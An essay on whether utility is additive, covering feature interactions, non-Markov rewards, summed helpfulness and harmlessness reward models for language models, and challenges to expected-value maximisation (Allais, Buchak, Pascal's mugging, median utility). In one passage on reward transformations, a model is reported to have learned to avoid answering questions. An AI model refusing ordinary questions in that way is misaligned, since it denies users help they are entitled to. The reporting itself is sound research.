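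A set of features is preferentially independent of the others if the ranking of outcomes that differ only in that set doesn't depend on the levels of the others. In 1960 the economist Gérard Debreu proved that a sum can represent complete and transitive preferences over three or more features if and only if every set of features is preferentially independent of the rest. The proof assumes features that vary continuously, as size and rent do. With only two features the condition is more complicated, but the shoes fail it. Without the right shoe, the shopper is indifferent between having the left shoe and not having it, so a sum must give the left shoe no value, even when the shopper already has the right one and the left would complete the pair.

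Debreu's sum represents only the ranking of outcomes, which isn't enough to calculate expected utility. Suppose a reader's utility for an answer is its accuracy times its clarity, each on a scale from 1 to 4. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, log(accuracy) + log(clarity), that ranks answers in the same order. The reader then chooses between an answer with accuracy 3 and clarity 2, and a coin toss between an answer with 4 for both and an answer with 1 for both. The reader prefers the toss, which has an expected utility of (16 + 1) / 2 = 8.5, against 6 for the certain answer. A system that maximised the expected sum of logarithms would choose the certain answer. A developer who had only the reader's rankings of finished answers couldn't tell which function to average.

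The economist Peter Fishburn's condition, additive independence, closes this gap. It requires a person to be indifferent between any two lotteries that give each feature the same chances of each level, however the lotteries combine the features. Given the four axioms, it holds if and only if the person's utility function is a sum over the features. The coin tosses for sunshine and sandwiches were its simplest case, and the shopper failed it by valuing one toss at 5 and the other at 0. The reader fails it too. A toss between 4s on both accuracy and clarity and 1s on both is worth 8.5 to the reader, while a toss over which of the two gets a 4 and which gets a 1 is worth 4.

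Preferences that fail Fishburn's test can still have a simple structure. In a 1976 textbook on decisions with multiple objectives, Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa worked with a weaker condition, utility independence. Fix all the features outside some set, and look at the person's preferences between lotteries over the features inside it. If those preferences are the same wherever we fix the rest, the set is utility independent. The gaps in utility may grow or shrink as the rest changes, but they must all do so by the same factor. If this holds for every set of features, the utility function is either a sum or a product of the form

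1 + K u(x) = [1 + K k₁u₁(x₁)] × [1 + K k₂u₂(x₂)] × …

where u and each uᵢ run from 0 to 1. The weight kᵢ is the utility of having feature i at its best and everything else at its worst, and K is whatever number makes the formula give 1 when everything is at its best. A positive K means that good features are worth more together than apart. A negative K means that they partly replace one another, and as K approaches 0 the product turns into a sum.

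Suppose the shopper would keep a lone shoe as a spare and values it at 1, against 10 for the pair. On a scale from 0 to 1 these become 0.1 and 1, so both weights are 0.1, and K is 80. With both shoes, (1 + 8) × (1 + 8) = 81 = 1 + 80 × 1, and with one shoe, 9 × 1 = 9 = 1 + 80 × 0.1. If a lone shoe is worth exactly nothing, the condition strictly fails, because without the right shoe, having the left one makes no difference. The utility is then a plain product, 10 times "has the left shoe" times "has the right shoe", with each factor either 0 or 1. Interactions need not take many extra numbers to describe, since Keeney and Raiffa's product uses only one more than a sum.

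### Value that depends on a few other features

The product form still treats all features alike, though in practice the value of a feature may depend on two or three of the others and on nothing else. Vassend's paper, from July 2026, is about finding out which. It uses a definition of conditional value from earlier work by Ronen Brafman and Yagil Engel,

u(x | y) = u(x, y) − u(y)

which is the amount that x adds once y is given. The left shoe has a value of 0 by itself and a conditional value of 10 given the right shoe. Vassend proves that, under mild assumptions, subtraction is the only definition that still works when the zero and the unit of utility change. A feature a is value independent of b given c if u(a | b, c) = u(a | c), so that learning b makes no difference to what a adds once we know c.

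The equation u(x, y) = u(y) + u(x | y) is true of any utility function, so it doesn't assume additivity. The utility of the whole is the sum of the utilities of its features only when conditioning makes no difference, so that u(x | y) = u(x).

Vassend then argues that causal knowledge can tell us which features should be value independent. Taking a headache pill is worth more to someone with a headache, but only because the pill relieves headaches. If the pill turned out to have no effect, its value should stop depending on the headache. More generally, once we fix the direct effects of something, the value it adds shouldn't depend on anything else, except possibly on its own causes. One of Vassend's examples is an antibiotic that can relieve symptoms but also cause an adverse reaction, which is more likely in patients with a certain risk factor. The risk factor matters to a doctor deciding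 whether to prescribe. But given that a patient improved and had no reaction, the risk factor makes no further difference to the value of having given the drug.

If a utility function obeys this rule, the utility of the whole is a sum with one term for each variable, where each term depends only on the variable and its direct effects:

u(X₁, …, Xₙ) = u(X₁ | effects of X₁) + … + u(Xₙ | effects of Xₙ)

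For the shoes, we'd add a third variable, whether the shopper can go for a walk. Both shoes contribute to it, and once we know whether the walk is possible, neither shoe adds any value. The sum is 10 for the walk plus 0 for each shoe. When the causal model changes, only some terms need revising. If a doctor learns of another side effect, for example, the new terms are the values of the side effect and of whatever causes it.

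The rule depends on the model including every shared effect of its variables. Someone may judge orange juice and a medicine separately until they learn that the two together cause a nasty side effect. Vassend thinks all decision-making relies on a tentative assumption that no such effect has been left out. That seems right for drugs, but it makes the method harder to apply to a chatbot's answer, where accuracy and tone interact mainly through the reader's reaction, which the developer may not observe. Vassend also limits the rule to things that can stand in causal relations, so it doesn't cover, for example, how the badness of lying depends on which ethical theory is true.

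Vassend's formula reduces to the familiar sum of rewards over steps when events form a chain, each causing the next, and the value each event adds doesn't depend on its effect.

### Preferences over courses of events

The best-known counterexamples to additivity across time steps come from *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021). They considered a designer who can communicate a task to a learning agent only through a Markov reward. The task might be a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of trajectories of a fixed length. They proved that each kind includes tasks that no Markov reward can express.

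Their first example has two rooms. Bob starts in the left room, and the second of two actions keeps him there forever. Alice accepts only the policy of taking the second action in the left room and the first action in the right room. No reward can make this policy better than taking the second action in both rooms, because Bob never reaches the right room under either policy. Bowling and colleagues point out that Alice's task breaks their assumption that preferences between policies follow from preferences between the trajectories they produce. Two policies with identical outcomes have the same expected utility under every utility function, additive or not, so this example doesn't support the view that utility belongs to whole outcomes. Alice might still have a good reason to care what Bob would do in the right room, but she would be valuing something other than what happens.

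The second example is more damaging to sums. Suppose both actions now lead from each room to the other. Alice accepts the two policies that take different actions in the two rooms, and rejects the two that take the same action in both. Under a Markov reward with a fixed discount, the value of a policy is an amount for its action in the left room plus an amount for its action in the right room. Call these amounts L₁ or L₂ and R₁ or R₂. If both acceptable policies are optimal, with value V, then

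L₁ + R₂ = V and L₂ + R₁ = V

Adding the two equations and regrouping gives (L₁ + R₁) + (L₂ + R₂) = 2V. Each bracket is the value of one rejected policy. Neither can exceed V, so both equal V, and the rejected policies are optimal too.

Bowling and colleagues trace this failure to temporal γ-indifference. After Bob takes the first action, Alice wants the second to follow, and after the second she wants the first. Her preference between the same two futures reverses depending on the past, but a discount between 0 and 1 can only shrink or remove the gap between them. A utility function over whole trajectories can represent her preference by giving 1 to every trajectory in which the actions alternate and 0 to every other. The same structure appears in less artificial tasks, such as Abel and colleagues' example of "always move in the same direction" on a grid. No Markov reward on positions makes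 the four policies of going steadily north, south, east or west better than all the others.

Abel and colleagues also tested how often such failures occur. They drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies at a time for small environments, most with four states and three actions, and used an algorithm to look for a suitable reward for each set. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward, and such failures became more common as the acceptable policies became less alike. Fewer sets failed when Alice asked only that every acceptable policy beat every unacceptable one, without requiring the acceptable ones to tie. These results show that the counterexamples aren't rare among all possible tasks. They are weak evidence about the tasks people want done, because those tasks are unlikely to resemble random sets of policies.

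But people often care about the past. They get used to luxuries, tire of repetition and want promises kept. A group can have history-dependent preferences even if none of its members do, for instance when the members discount the future at different rates. In *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, Haskell (2026) asks how much of the past a decision-maker with such preferences has to remember. Two histories count as equivalent if they end in the same physical state, every plan for the future is equally good after either, and both conditions still hold whenever the same further step is added to each history. The decision-maker then needs to remember only which set of equivalent histories their own belongs to.

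Suppose someone drinks tea or coffee on ten occasions. Each coffee is worth less than the one before, and every tea is worth the same. There are 1,024 possible histories, but only the number of coffees matters, so they fall into 11 groups. Haskell proves that, under six axioms and a technical condition, grouping histories in this way is always possible and gives the smallest memory that allows step-by-step evaluation of plans.

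Haskell doesn't require a sum at any point. One function combines present consumption with the value of the future, and another combines the values of the possible futures into a single number. The second function can be a probability-weighted average but doesn't have to be, so the theory also covers people who reject expected utility. The smallest memory may still be large, and in the worst case it is the entire history. Haskell also assumes that the decision-maker can compare the same plan across different pasts, such as after a trauma and after a triumph, which is a demanding assumption for people paid to compare chatbot responses.

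### Adding scores for helpfulness and harmlessness

Sums over features are common in the training of language models. Developers often train one reward model on judgements of helpfulness and another on judgements of harmlessness. According to *UC-MOA* (Cheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025), the standard method then maximises a weighted sum of the scores. In such a sum, an excellent score for one quality can make up for a terrible score for the other.

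Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, use two responses to illustrate the problem. Raters prefer the first to an acceptable reference response 90% of the time on both helpfulness and harmlessness. They prefer the second only 45% of the time on one quality, but 99% on the other. A response's Bradley–Terry score relative to the reference is the logarithm of the odds that raters prefer it, so the first response gets 2.2 + 2.2 = 4.4 and the second gets −0.2 + 4.6 = 4.4. Training on the raw sum therefore treats them as equally good.

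Wang and colleagues replace each score r with

log σ(r − r_ref)

where σ is the logistic function in the Bradley–Terry model and r_ref is the score of the reference response. The result is the logarithm of the chance that a rater prefers the response to the reference. The function is concave, meaning that it rises more and more slowly. Raising that chance from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.3 to the raw score, which at their example setting makes the trained model ten times as likely to give the better response, relative to the starting model. After the transformation, the same improvement makes it only 1.01 times as likely. And because adding logarithms corresponds to multiplying probabilities, the sum of two transformed scores is the logarithm of the chance that the response beats the reference on both qualities, provided that raters' judgements of the two are independent for any given response. The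 balanced response now has a chance of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, against 0.45 × 0.99 = 0.45 for the lopsided one.

To test the method, Wang and colleagues trained two small reward models on public data from the AI company Anthropic, one on 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and the other on 42,000 for harmlessness. They then used both to train a small version of Google's PaLM 2. The reference for harmlessness was a refusal such as "I can't answer that". For helpfulness, it was a score that only about 15% of the starting model's responses exceeded. They repeated the training with different penalties for drifting from the starting model and had a separate model judge the results. The transformed sum did better than the raw sum at every amount of drift. The raw sum usually made the model worse on one of the two qualities, and its results declined when the model drifted far.

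In *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2026) applied a different curve, borrowed from economics, to the harmlessness score and left the helpfulness score unchanged. In their preferred setting, a harmlessness score r above zero becomes log(r + 1), and a score below zero becomes 2r. A response with 5 for helpfulness and −3 for harmlessness has a raw total of 2, as does a response with 1 for each. After the transformation, the first totals 5 − 6 = −1 and the second totals 1 + 0.7 = 1.7.

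They trained one copy of Google's two-billion-parameter Gemma model on the raw sum and another on the bent one, and a larger Gemma model compared their responses. Excluding ties, it preferred the bent-score model's response in 75% of the harmlessness comparisons and 52% of the helpfulness comparisons. But 55% of the harmlessness comparisons were ties, so the bent-score model won about 34% of all harmlessness comparisons and lost about 11%.

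Maura-Rivero and colleagues also tested each half of the curve separately. With only the flattening above zero, which gives diminishing returns, the model won 7% of the untied helpfulness comparisons because it had learned to avoid answering questions. With only the doubled penalty below zero, it won 65% for harmlessness and 60% for helpfulness, so it did about as well overall as it had with the full curve.

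The 2025 version of the paper gives a more serious reason for doubt. In it, Maura-Rivero and colleagues report further runs in which they transformed the helpfulness score instead. In a few of these runs, the transformation amounts to adding a constant, which shouldn't affect what training favours. When the constant was 0, every comparison was a tie, as expected. When it was 3, the new model won 75% of the untied harmlessness comparisons and 52% of the helpfulness ones, the same as the headline result. When it was 5, the figures were 47% and 57%. If a change that shouldn't matter can move the win rate this much, the headline result may be an accident of training. Wang and colleagues' results are stronger evidence, because their improvement persisted across many runs with different penalties.

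Even so, these experiments don't show that people's preferences over helpfulness and harmlessness aren't additive. Adding transformed scores still gives a utility of the form f(helpfulness) + g(harmlessness), which passes Fishburn's test whatever the functions f and g are. Suppose one coin flip decides between a response with a 90% chance of beating the reference on each quality and a response with a 10% chance on each. A second flip decides which quality gets the 90% chance and which gets the 10%. Wang and colleagues' utility averages log 0.9 + log 0.1 for both flips. Someone who wanted the best chance of a response that beats the reference on both qualities would prefer the first flip, with an average chance of (0.81 + 0.01) / 2 = 0.41, to the second, with 0.09. Wang and colleagues chose the logarithm because, combined with the drift penalty, it makes the trained model favour each of the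 starting model's responses in proportion to that chance. Their results are evidence that raw Bradley–Terry scores are the wrong numbers to add. To represent an interaction between the qualities, the developer needs a function that takes in all the scores at once.

Cheng and colleagues use functions of this kind. They train a set of neural networks, each of which combines all the scores into one utility that rises with each score, and then train a single language model to respond according to whichever network it is given. They report better trade-offs between the scores than earlier methods achieved. The networks can represent interactions between helpfulness and harmlessness. But Cheng and colleagues train them to differ from one another as much as possible, and users express their wishes as a weight for each quality, so the procedure does not identify which interactions a user's preferences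 contain.

### Describing outcomes more finely

Defenders of sums reply to all these examples that the description of the outcome left something out. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz makes this case in a blog post, *Is value additive?*. He enjoys cycling and he enjoys music, but not both at once, because doing both makes it impossible to focus on either. Being able to focus is therefore a further thing that matters. Kant supposedly held that happiness is good in a virtuous person but not in a vicious one, and Schwarz suggests that the missing value is people getting what they deserve. The shopper likewise cares about having a wearable pair, not about each shoe separately.

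Schwarz offers additivity as a "regulative structural constraint for thinking about value", not as a discovery about people's preferences. On this view, if the value of a whole isn't the sum of the values on our list, the list is wrong and we should revise it. This can be good advice, because it prompts us to look for the reason behind an interaction, and that reason is often one the person would recognise. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* similarly suggests that separability may be a test of whether we have found a person's basic desires.

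The textbook also shows that more detail can make a sum worse. A tenant gives a small central flat +2 for location, −1 for size and −3 for rent, and a suburban flat −2, +3 and −1. The suburban flat wins, 0 to −2. If the tenant then adds one point to the central flat for its short commute and another for getting up later, and subtracts the same points from the suburban flat, the central flat wins, 0 to −2. But the commute and the extra sleep are part of what made the location good, so the longer list counts the same advantage three times. The list has to be complete without overlapping, and adding items doesn't ensure that.

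The argument also has a technical gap. Schwarz relies on background assumptions to get from separability to a sum, and a reader's comment on the post questions one of them. The assumption is, roughly, that if one level of a feature makes the whole better than some target and another makes it worse, a third level will match the target exactly. If the feature combines happiness with desert, the possible values for deserving people and for undeserving people might form two ranges with nothing in between. Schwarz accepts that the assumption could fail, but doubts that this is a serious problem. Yes-or-no features have no levels in between, and for them separability doesn't guarantee a sum. In 1959 Charles Kraft, John Pratt and Abraham Seidenberg found a ranking of the combinations of five such features that is fully separable but that no sum can represent.

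If no better list turns up, Schwarz allows the whole outcome to count as the only thing that matters, which leaves a sum with a single term. The equivalent for steps in time is the uninformative version of the reward hypothesis, in which the reward may depend on the entire past. If h is the history so far and t the next transition, the reward is

r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h)

In Vassend's notation, r(t; h) is u(t | h), the conditional value of the transition given everything before it. Alice can now express her preference, because the reward for Bob's second action can depend on his first. However, Bowling and colleagues note that computing the reward generally requires complete memory of the history, so an agent with limited memory may be unable to do it.

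Often a little memory is enough. Bob's task requires a record of only his last action. *Reward Machines* (2020) describes a general method in which a device switches between a few internal states as events occur, and the reward depends on the current state. In one example, an agent gets 1 for reaching an office, but the episode ends without a reward if the agent breaks a decoration on the way. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that, in a two-state environment much like Bob's, such devices can express a ranking of policies that Markov rewards can't. But a device with finitely many states can't keep an unlimited count, for instance of how often an agent has visited a room.

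Enlarging the state in this way needn't make learning much harder. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes* (2025) relies on the fact that the environment behaves the same way whatever the device remembers, so an agent can learn how the environment works once and learn the memory separately. But the method assumes someone has supplied the device and the agent can see its state. When the reward comes from human feedback, the developer has to find out what the raters' preferences depend on.

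Taken to its limit, the reply makes additivity true of everyone, because any preferences that satisfy the four axioms are additive over some description. The claim that a person's utility is a sum is therefore uninformative until we specify the description. We can measure how informative the claim is by counting the numbers needed to write down the utility function. With ten yes-or-no features, the counts are as follows, including the numbers that set the zero and the unit.

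| Form of the utility function | Numbers needed |
|---|---|
| Sum over features | 11 |
| Keeney and Raiffa's product | 12 |
| Sum with an extra term for every pair of features | 56 |
| Vassend's causal sum, if each feature has at most two direct effects | at most 80 |
| Separate utility for every combination | 1,024 |

A sum over ten features predicts the utility of 1,013 combinations that nobody has asked about. If those predictions are right, the person's preferences have that structure. Assigning a separate utility to every combination fits whatever the person says but predicts nothing about combinations they haven't seen. Adding the feature "has a wearable pair" to the shoe example is much closer to using a sum over ten features. It correctly implies that the shopper will pay nothing for a second left shoe, and that someone who already owns the right shoe will pay as much for the left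 one as other people pay for both.

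## The view that expected value is the wrong rule

A rescuer can save one life for certain or take a 1% chance of saving 1,000. In *On expected utility*, Carlsmith (2022) defends taking the chance because it saves ten lives on average, while admitting that it will probably save nobody. People who would rather save the one life often conclude that something is wrong with maximising expected value.

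Some critics of expected value are really objecting to a utility function that adds up lives. A rescuer might have to choose between saving one life for certain and taking a 1% chance of saving 1,000. If utility is the number of lives saved, the gamble has an expected utility of 0.01 × 1,000 = 10, and the certain rescue has a utility of 1. If utility is the square root of the number of lives saved, the gamble has an expected utility of 0.01 × √1,000 ≈ 0.32, and the certain rescue still has a utility of 1. A rescuer with the square-root utility refuses the gamble and still maximises expected utility. That utility isn't additive over lives, because the first life adds 1 and the thousandth adds about 0.016.

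Critics sometimes propose a different kind of average without noticing that it amounts to maximising the expected value of a different utility function. One suggestion is to use the geometric mean, so that an even chance of 1 or 100 is worth 10 instead of 50.5. As long as every utility is positive, this gives exactly the same choices as maximising the expected logarithm of utility, so a person who follows it still satisfies all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms.

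Carlsmith's *On expected utility, part 2* gives three arguments for the gamble, and the square-root rescuer can resist two of them. The first breaks a small probability into a chain of coin flips. Suppose you would always swap a certainty of saving some number of people for an even chance of saving twice as many. After seven swaps, you have traded one certain life for a 0.8% chance of saving 128, and a 1% chance of saving 1,000 is clearly better than that. The argument still works if you demand 2.6 times as many lives at each flip. The square-root rescuer demands four times as many, which comes to 16,384 lives after seven flips, far more than the 1,000 the gamble offers.

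The second argument starts with an urn of 100 balls, where drawing ball 1 saves all 1,000 people and drawing any other ball saves nobody. It shouldn't matter to anyone whether ball 1 or ball 2 saves Bob, one of the 1,000, since the two balls are equally likely to be drawn. If we keep moving people in this way until each ball saves ten, the gamble becomes ten lives saved for certain. The square-root rescuer agrees that saving ten people for certain is better than saving one, but thinks spreading the lives over more balls improved the gamble. The claim that the moves make no difference therefore depends on additivity over lives.

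In the third argument, the 1,000 people are drowning and the safe option saves one of them at random. Each person has a 0.1% chance of rescue under the safe option and a 1% chance under the gamble, so all of them would want the rescuer to gamble. The argument assumes that the rescuer should follow everyone's preferences about risk when they agree, which is also a central assumption of Harsanyi's theorem on adding utilities across people. The argument doesn't assume that the rescuer's utility is a sum.

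Carlsmith rejects the most familiar defence of averaging, that it works out best in the long run. A person may face a given choice only once, and repeated gambles can all fail together. If there is a 5% chance that an asteroid is heading for Earth, and everyone who maximises expected utility works on deflecting it, there is a 95% chance that their effort is wasted. The long-run defence also assumes that utilities from separate choices add up, which Megiddo showed the axioms don't imply. A defence of averaging therefore has to rest on the axioms, and the most serious objections are to those axioms.

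### The Allais choices

In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais described two choices that no utility function can explain. Ahmed, in *Lara Buchak's Risk and Rationality*, sets them up as the draw of a number from 1 to 100:

| Gamble | Number 1 | Numbers 2–11 | Numbers 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $0 | $5 million | $0 |
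| D | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |

According to Thoma and Weisberg (2017), in *Risk writ large*, most people prefer A to B, and many of them also prefer C to D. Write u₀, u₁ and u₅ for the utilities of the three prizes. Preferring A to B requires

u₁ > 0.01u₀ + 0.89u₁ + 0.1u₅, or 0.11u₁ > 0.01u₀ + 0.1u₅

and preferring C to D requires

0.9u₀ + 0.1u₅ > 0.89u₀ + 0.11u₁, or 0.01u₀ + 0.1u₅ > 0.11u₁

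These contradict each other whatever the three utilities are, so taking square roots can't help. The preferences break the independence axiom. A and B pay the same as each other on numbers 12 to 100, and so do C and D. The axiom lets us ignore those numbers, and on the other 11 the choice between A and B is identical to the choice between C and D.

A review of *Risk and Rationality* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews lists three possible responses: reject expected utility, call the preferences irrational, or describe the prizes differently. Carlsmith isn't much troubled by the Allais choices, and thinks independence looks attractive once fear, nervousness and regret count as part of the prizes. Someone who draws number 1 after choosing B gets nothing and also knows they turned down a certain million. Suppose u₀ = 0, u₁ = 1 and u₅ = 2, and this outcome, with its regret, has utility −x. B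 is then worth 1.09 − 0.01x, which is less than A's value of 1 if x is above 9. The regret would have to be more than nine times as bad as winning a million is good. Some people may feel regret that strongly, but for everyone else this reply changes the example without explaining their choice.

The Allais preferences are easier to call irrational if people give them up on reflection. In *Replies to Commentators*, Buchak (2017) cites a 1968 study in which MacCrimmon asked people to make the Allais choices and then say which of two prepared arguments was more logical. About 40% chose the Allais pattern, but 80% favoured the argument for it over the argument for independence. In a second experiment, which described the options less numerically, 50% favoured the Allais argument. Buchak adds that people tend to stick with these preferences after hearing the case against them, unlike people with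 circular preferences. These findings count against the reply that people depart from the axioms only through haste or limited brainpower, though they don't prove that the Allais preferences are rational.

### Weighting the chance of doing better

The philosopher Lara Buchak developed a rule that permits the Allais preferences, called risk-weighted expected utility. List a gamble's possible utilities from worst to best as u₁, u₂, u₃ and so on. Let P₂ be the chance of getting at least u₂, P₃ the chance of getting at least u₃, and so on. The gamble's value is

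u₁ + r(P₂)(u₂ − u₁) + r(P₃)(u₃ − u₂) + …

The rule starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by r(p), where p is the chance of doing at least that well. If r(p) = p, the rule is the same as expected utility. If r(p) is smaller than p, improvements count for less and the worst outcomes matter more.

Buchak's usual example is r(p) = p², with utilities of 0, 1 and 2 for the three prizes. The value of gamble B starts at 0. Its 99% chance of paying at least $1 million adds 0.99² × 1 = 0.9801, and its 10% chance of paying $5 million adds 0.1² × 1 = 0.01.

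| Gamble | Expected utility | Risk-weighted expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1.09 | 0.9901 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| D | 0.11 | 0.0121 |

In the second column, A is above B and C is above D, which matches most people's preferences. Buchak thinks this captures the reasons people give. C and D have the same worst outcome and almost the same chance of it, so one might as well try for the bigger prize. With A, the worst outcome is a million dollars, which outweighs everything else.

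But people can have other reasons for the same choices. In a 2003 study by Oliver that used health outcomes instead of money, 14 of 38 people showed the Allais pattern, and seven of them explained both choices. Two gave reasons that suggest weighting of this kind, two gave reasons that suggest an unstable view of what counts as a loss, and three gave a mixture. Seven people are too few to show which explanation is more common.

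Under Buchak's rule, a third rescuer could value lives additively and still save the one life. If r(p) = p², this rescuer values the gamble at 0.01² × 1,000 = 0.1, which is less than 1. The square-root rescuer makes the same choice because of a curved utility function, so a developer who saw only this choice couldn't tell whether it came from the person's utility function or their attitude to risk. To distinguish the two explanations, the developer would need choices like Allais's, in which the shared part of two gambles changes.

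Thoma and Weisberg object that a million dollars is a gamble over how the winner's life will go, not a final outcome, and Buchak's rule gives different answers depending on whether we spell that gamble out. For example, with r(p) = p², equal chances of utilities 0, 1 and 2 have a risk-weighted value of 4/9 + 1/9 = 5/9. If we instead treat the two worse outcomes as a single outcome, that outcome is an even chance of 0 or 1, which has a risk-weighted value of 1/4. The whole gamble is then a 2/3 chance of 1/4 and a 1/3 chance of 2, which is worth 4/9. Expected utility is 1 under both descriptions.

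When Thoma and Weisberg replaced each prize with a bell curve of possible utilities, with a standard deviation of 0.2, the values of A and B became 0.887 and 0.900. B now ranked above A, while C still ranked above D, so the rule matched expected utility and no longer explained the Allais preferences. Other powers of p didn't fix this. A standard deviation of 0.1 made a fix possible, but only for someone almost certain that life would turn out better with the million than without it.

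Buchak replies that a bell curve is the wrong shape. A million dollars makes the worst lives much less likely, so the curve should have a long tail on one side only. With tails like that and a smaller gap between $1 million and $5 million, the Allais preferences return at standard deviations up to about 0.17. Buchak also argues that people take the example as stated and treat the million as certain. The second reply is more convincing, since nobody knows what curves people have in mind, but it defends the rule only for idealised cases. A developer applying the rule to a chatbot's answers would have to decide where outcomes end, because an answer is also a gamble over what the reader does with it.

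### Money pumps and planning ahead

Defenders of the axioms often argue that anyone who breaks them will end up worse off. Carlsmith describes a money pump for people who violate independence, in which each trade looks good but the whole series loses money. The same argument applies to the chooser in Buchak's example.

Suppose the chooser holds gamble B and pays a small fee to swap it for A, because the chooser values A at 1 and B at 0.9901. The organiser then draws the number and announces only whether it is 11 or lower. If it is higher, both gambles pay $1 million. If it is 11 or lower, A pays $1 million for certain and B has a 10/11 chance of paying $5 million. The chooser now values B at (10/11)² × 2 ≈ 1.65, so pays another fee to swap back. Whatever the number, the chooser ends up with what B would have paid without any swaps, minus one or two fees.

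Buchak answers arguments of this sort by saying that a sensible person looks ahead, and she illustrates this with an example from the philosopher James Joyce. Jacob's utility is linear in money, and he uses r(p) = p². One bookmaker offers him a 10-cent bet that pays $1 if an event with a 30% chance occurs. Another offers to buy the same bet from him for 50 cents. Taken alone, the bet is worth 0.3² × $1 = 9 cents to Jacob, so he won't buy it. If he doesn't already own the bet, he won't sell it for less than 51 cents, because he gives extra weight to the chance of having to pay out. If he considers each offer separately, he turns both down and misses a certain profit of 40 cents. If he knows that both offers are coming, he compares the four possible plans and accepts both. If he doesn't know about the second offer, he misses the profit through ignorance, which isn't irrational.

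This works well for Jacob, because once he has bought the bet he also wants to sell it. The Allais chooser is in a harder position, because a chooser who looks ahead can swap B for A only by resolving not to swap back, and must keep that resolution after a low number has made B look better. So the pump shows that the chooser must sometimes either stick to a plan they would no longer choose or keep a gamble they like less, not that they will lose money. Carlsmith thinks a person should make the same choice before a coin is flipped as they would afterwards, and people who agree will find both options unattractive.

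Carlsmith also argues for independence on the grounds that expected utility is itself a sum over possibilities. If a person's ranking of what happens in some possible situations never depends on what would happen in the others, a sum over the situations can represent their preferences, much as in Debreu's theorem about features. The Allais chooser rejects this separation between possibilities, much as a shopper who wants a pair of shoes rejects valuing each shoe separately. But two shoes can be useful together, whereas only one of the possible outcomes will happen. A defender of the Allais preferences therefore needs a reason to care about the pattern of outcomes as a whole, and Buchak's reason is the importance of the worst outcome.

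### Very small chances of very large prizes

The St Petersburg game, which Daniel Bernoulli discussed in 1738, raises a different problem. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox*, a player flips a coin until it lands tails and wins $2ⁿ, where n is the number of flips. The player has a 1/2 chance of winning $2, a 1/4 chance of $4, a 1/8 chance of $8 and so on. Each possibility adds $1 to the expected prize, so the total is infinite, and someone who maximised expected money would pay any price to play. But the entry points out that the player has an even chance of winning only $2, and an earlier edition quotes the philosopher Ian Hacking's estimate that "few of us would pay even $25 to enter such a game."

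Bernoulli's solution was to let each extra dollar count for less. If utility is the logarithm of the prize, the game is worth as much as $4 for certain. So the original paradox is an objection to adding up dollars. But it returns if the prizes grow faster. If the prize is e^(2ⁿ) dollars, its logarithm is 2ⁿ and the expected utility is infinite. According to *St. Petersburg paradox*, Karl Menger was the first to point out that such a game exists for every utility function without an upper limit.

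Pascal's mugging creates the same difficulty without infinitely many prizes. A stranger asks you for $5 and promises something enormous in return. Suppose that giving up the $5 costs you one unit of utility and that you think there is one chance in a trillion that the stranger is telling the truth. If your utility has no upper limit, the stranger can promise something worth more than a trillion units, and you then maximise expected utility by paying. The square-root rescuer has the same problem, because they would give up saving one person for certain to take a one-in-a-million chance of saving more than a trillion people.

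One reply is that a bigger promise is less believable. If the probability always falls at least as fast as the promise grows, the stranger gains nothing by naming a larger number. Critics answer that some gigantic numbers can be described very briefly, and that if you assigned a probability tiny enough to cancel them, almost no evidence could change your mind.

The other reply is to put a ceiling on utility. If nothing could be more than 1,000 units better than your present situation, you would give up one unit only for a chance of gain above 1 in 1,000. Some sets of axioms require a ceiling. Peter Fishburn showed that Leonard Savage's do, and Carlsmith notes that the essays' proof of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem assumes one. Carlsmith leans towards a bounded utility function but doesn't expect to like the result.

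If every life saved adds the same amount of utility and there is no limit to how many lives could be at stake, utility has no ceiling, so imposing one means giving up additivity. Someone who keeps additivity and also ranks options by expected value has to accept that, for any certain rescue, a tiny chance of saving enough people is better. Most people who find that conclusion absurd reject expected value, but they could reject additivity instead.

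### The median instead of the mean

In *Median utility rather than mean?*, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong proposes using the median instead of the average. A median maximiser chooses the option with the best middle outcome, the one it has an even chance of matching or beating. This requires only a ranking of outcomes, not a measure of how much better one is than another. The median maximiser ignores Pascal's mugger, because paying would most likely leave it $5 poorer, and it wouldn't pay more than a few dollars to play the St Petersburg game.

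Armstrong accepts that maximising median utility violates independence and continuity. Given a choice between a certain utility of 1 and a gamble with a 60% chance of 2 and a 40% chance of 0, a median maximiser takes the gamble, because its median is 2. If either choice then has a 20% chance of being replaced by 0, the preference reverses. The certain option becomes an 80% chance of 1, with a median of 1, and the gamble becomes a 48% chance of 2, with a median of 0.

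Armstrong's main defence is that people should choose one policy for their whole lives instead of making each choice separately. Over many independent choices of similar size, the total tends to stay close to its average, so the best median and the best mean are nearly the same. In the rescue example, a median maximiser who faces the choice once saves the one life. If they expect to face it at least 69 times, with a separate 1% chance each time, always gambling gives them a better than even chance of winning at least once. At 69 times, always gambling has a median of 1,000 lives, against 69 for always playing safe.

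Seatbelts are a harder test. If a lifetime of driving without one carries less than a 50% chance of death, the median outcome is survival, so a median maximiser wouldn't wear one. Armstrong replies that life contains many such risks, and a policy that ignored them all would probably be fatal. But the median maximiser would then take only enough precautions to bring the total risk of death just below 50%. Adding separate risks of serious and light injury makes it more careful but doesn't remove the problem. One reader imagines a policy that could lead to one pony, two ponies, or the conversion of the universe into paperclips. If one pony is the median outcome, the median maximiser is satisfied with the policy, however bad the paperclips are.

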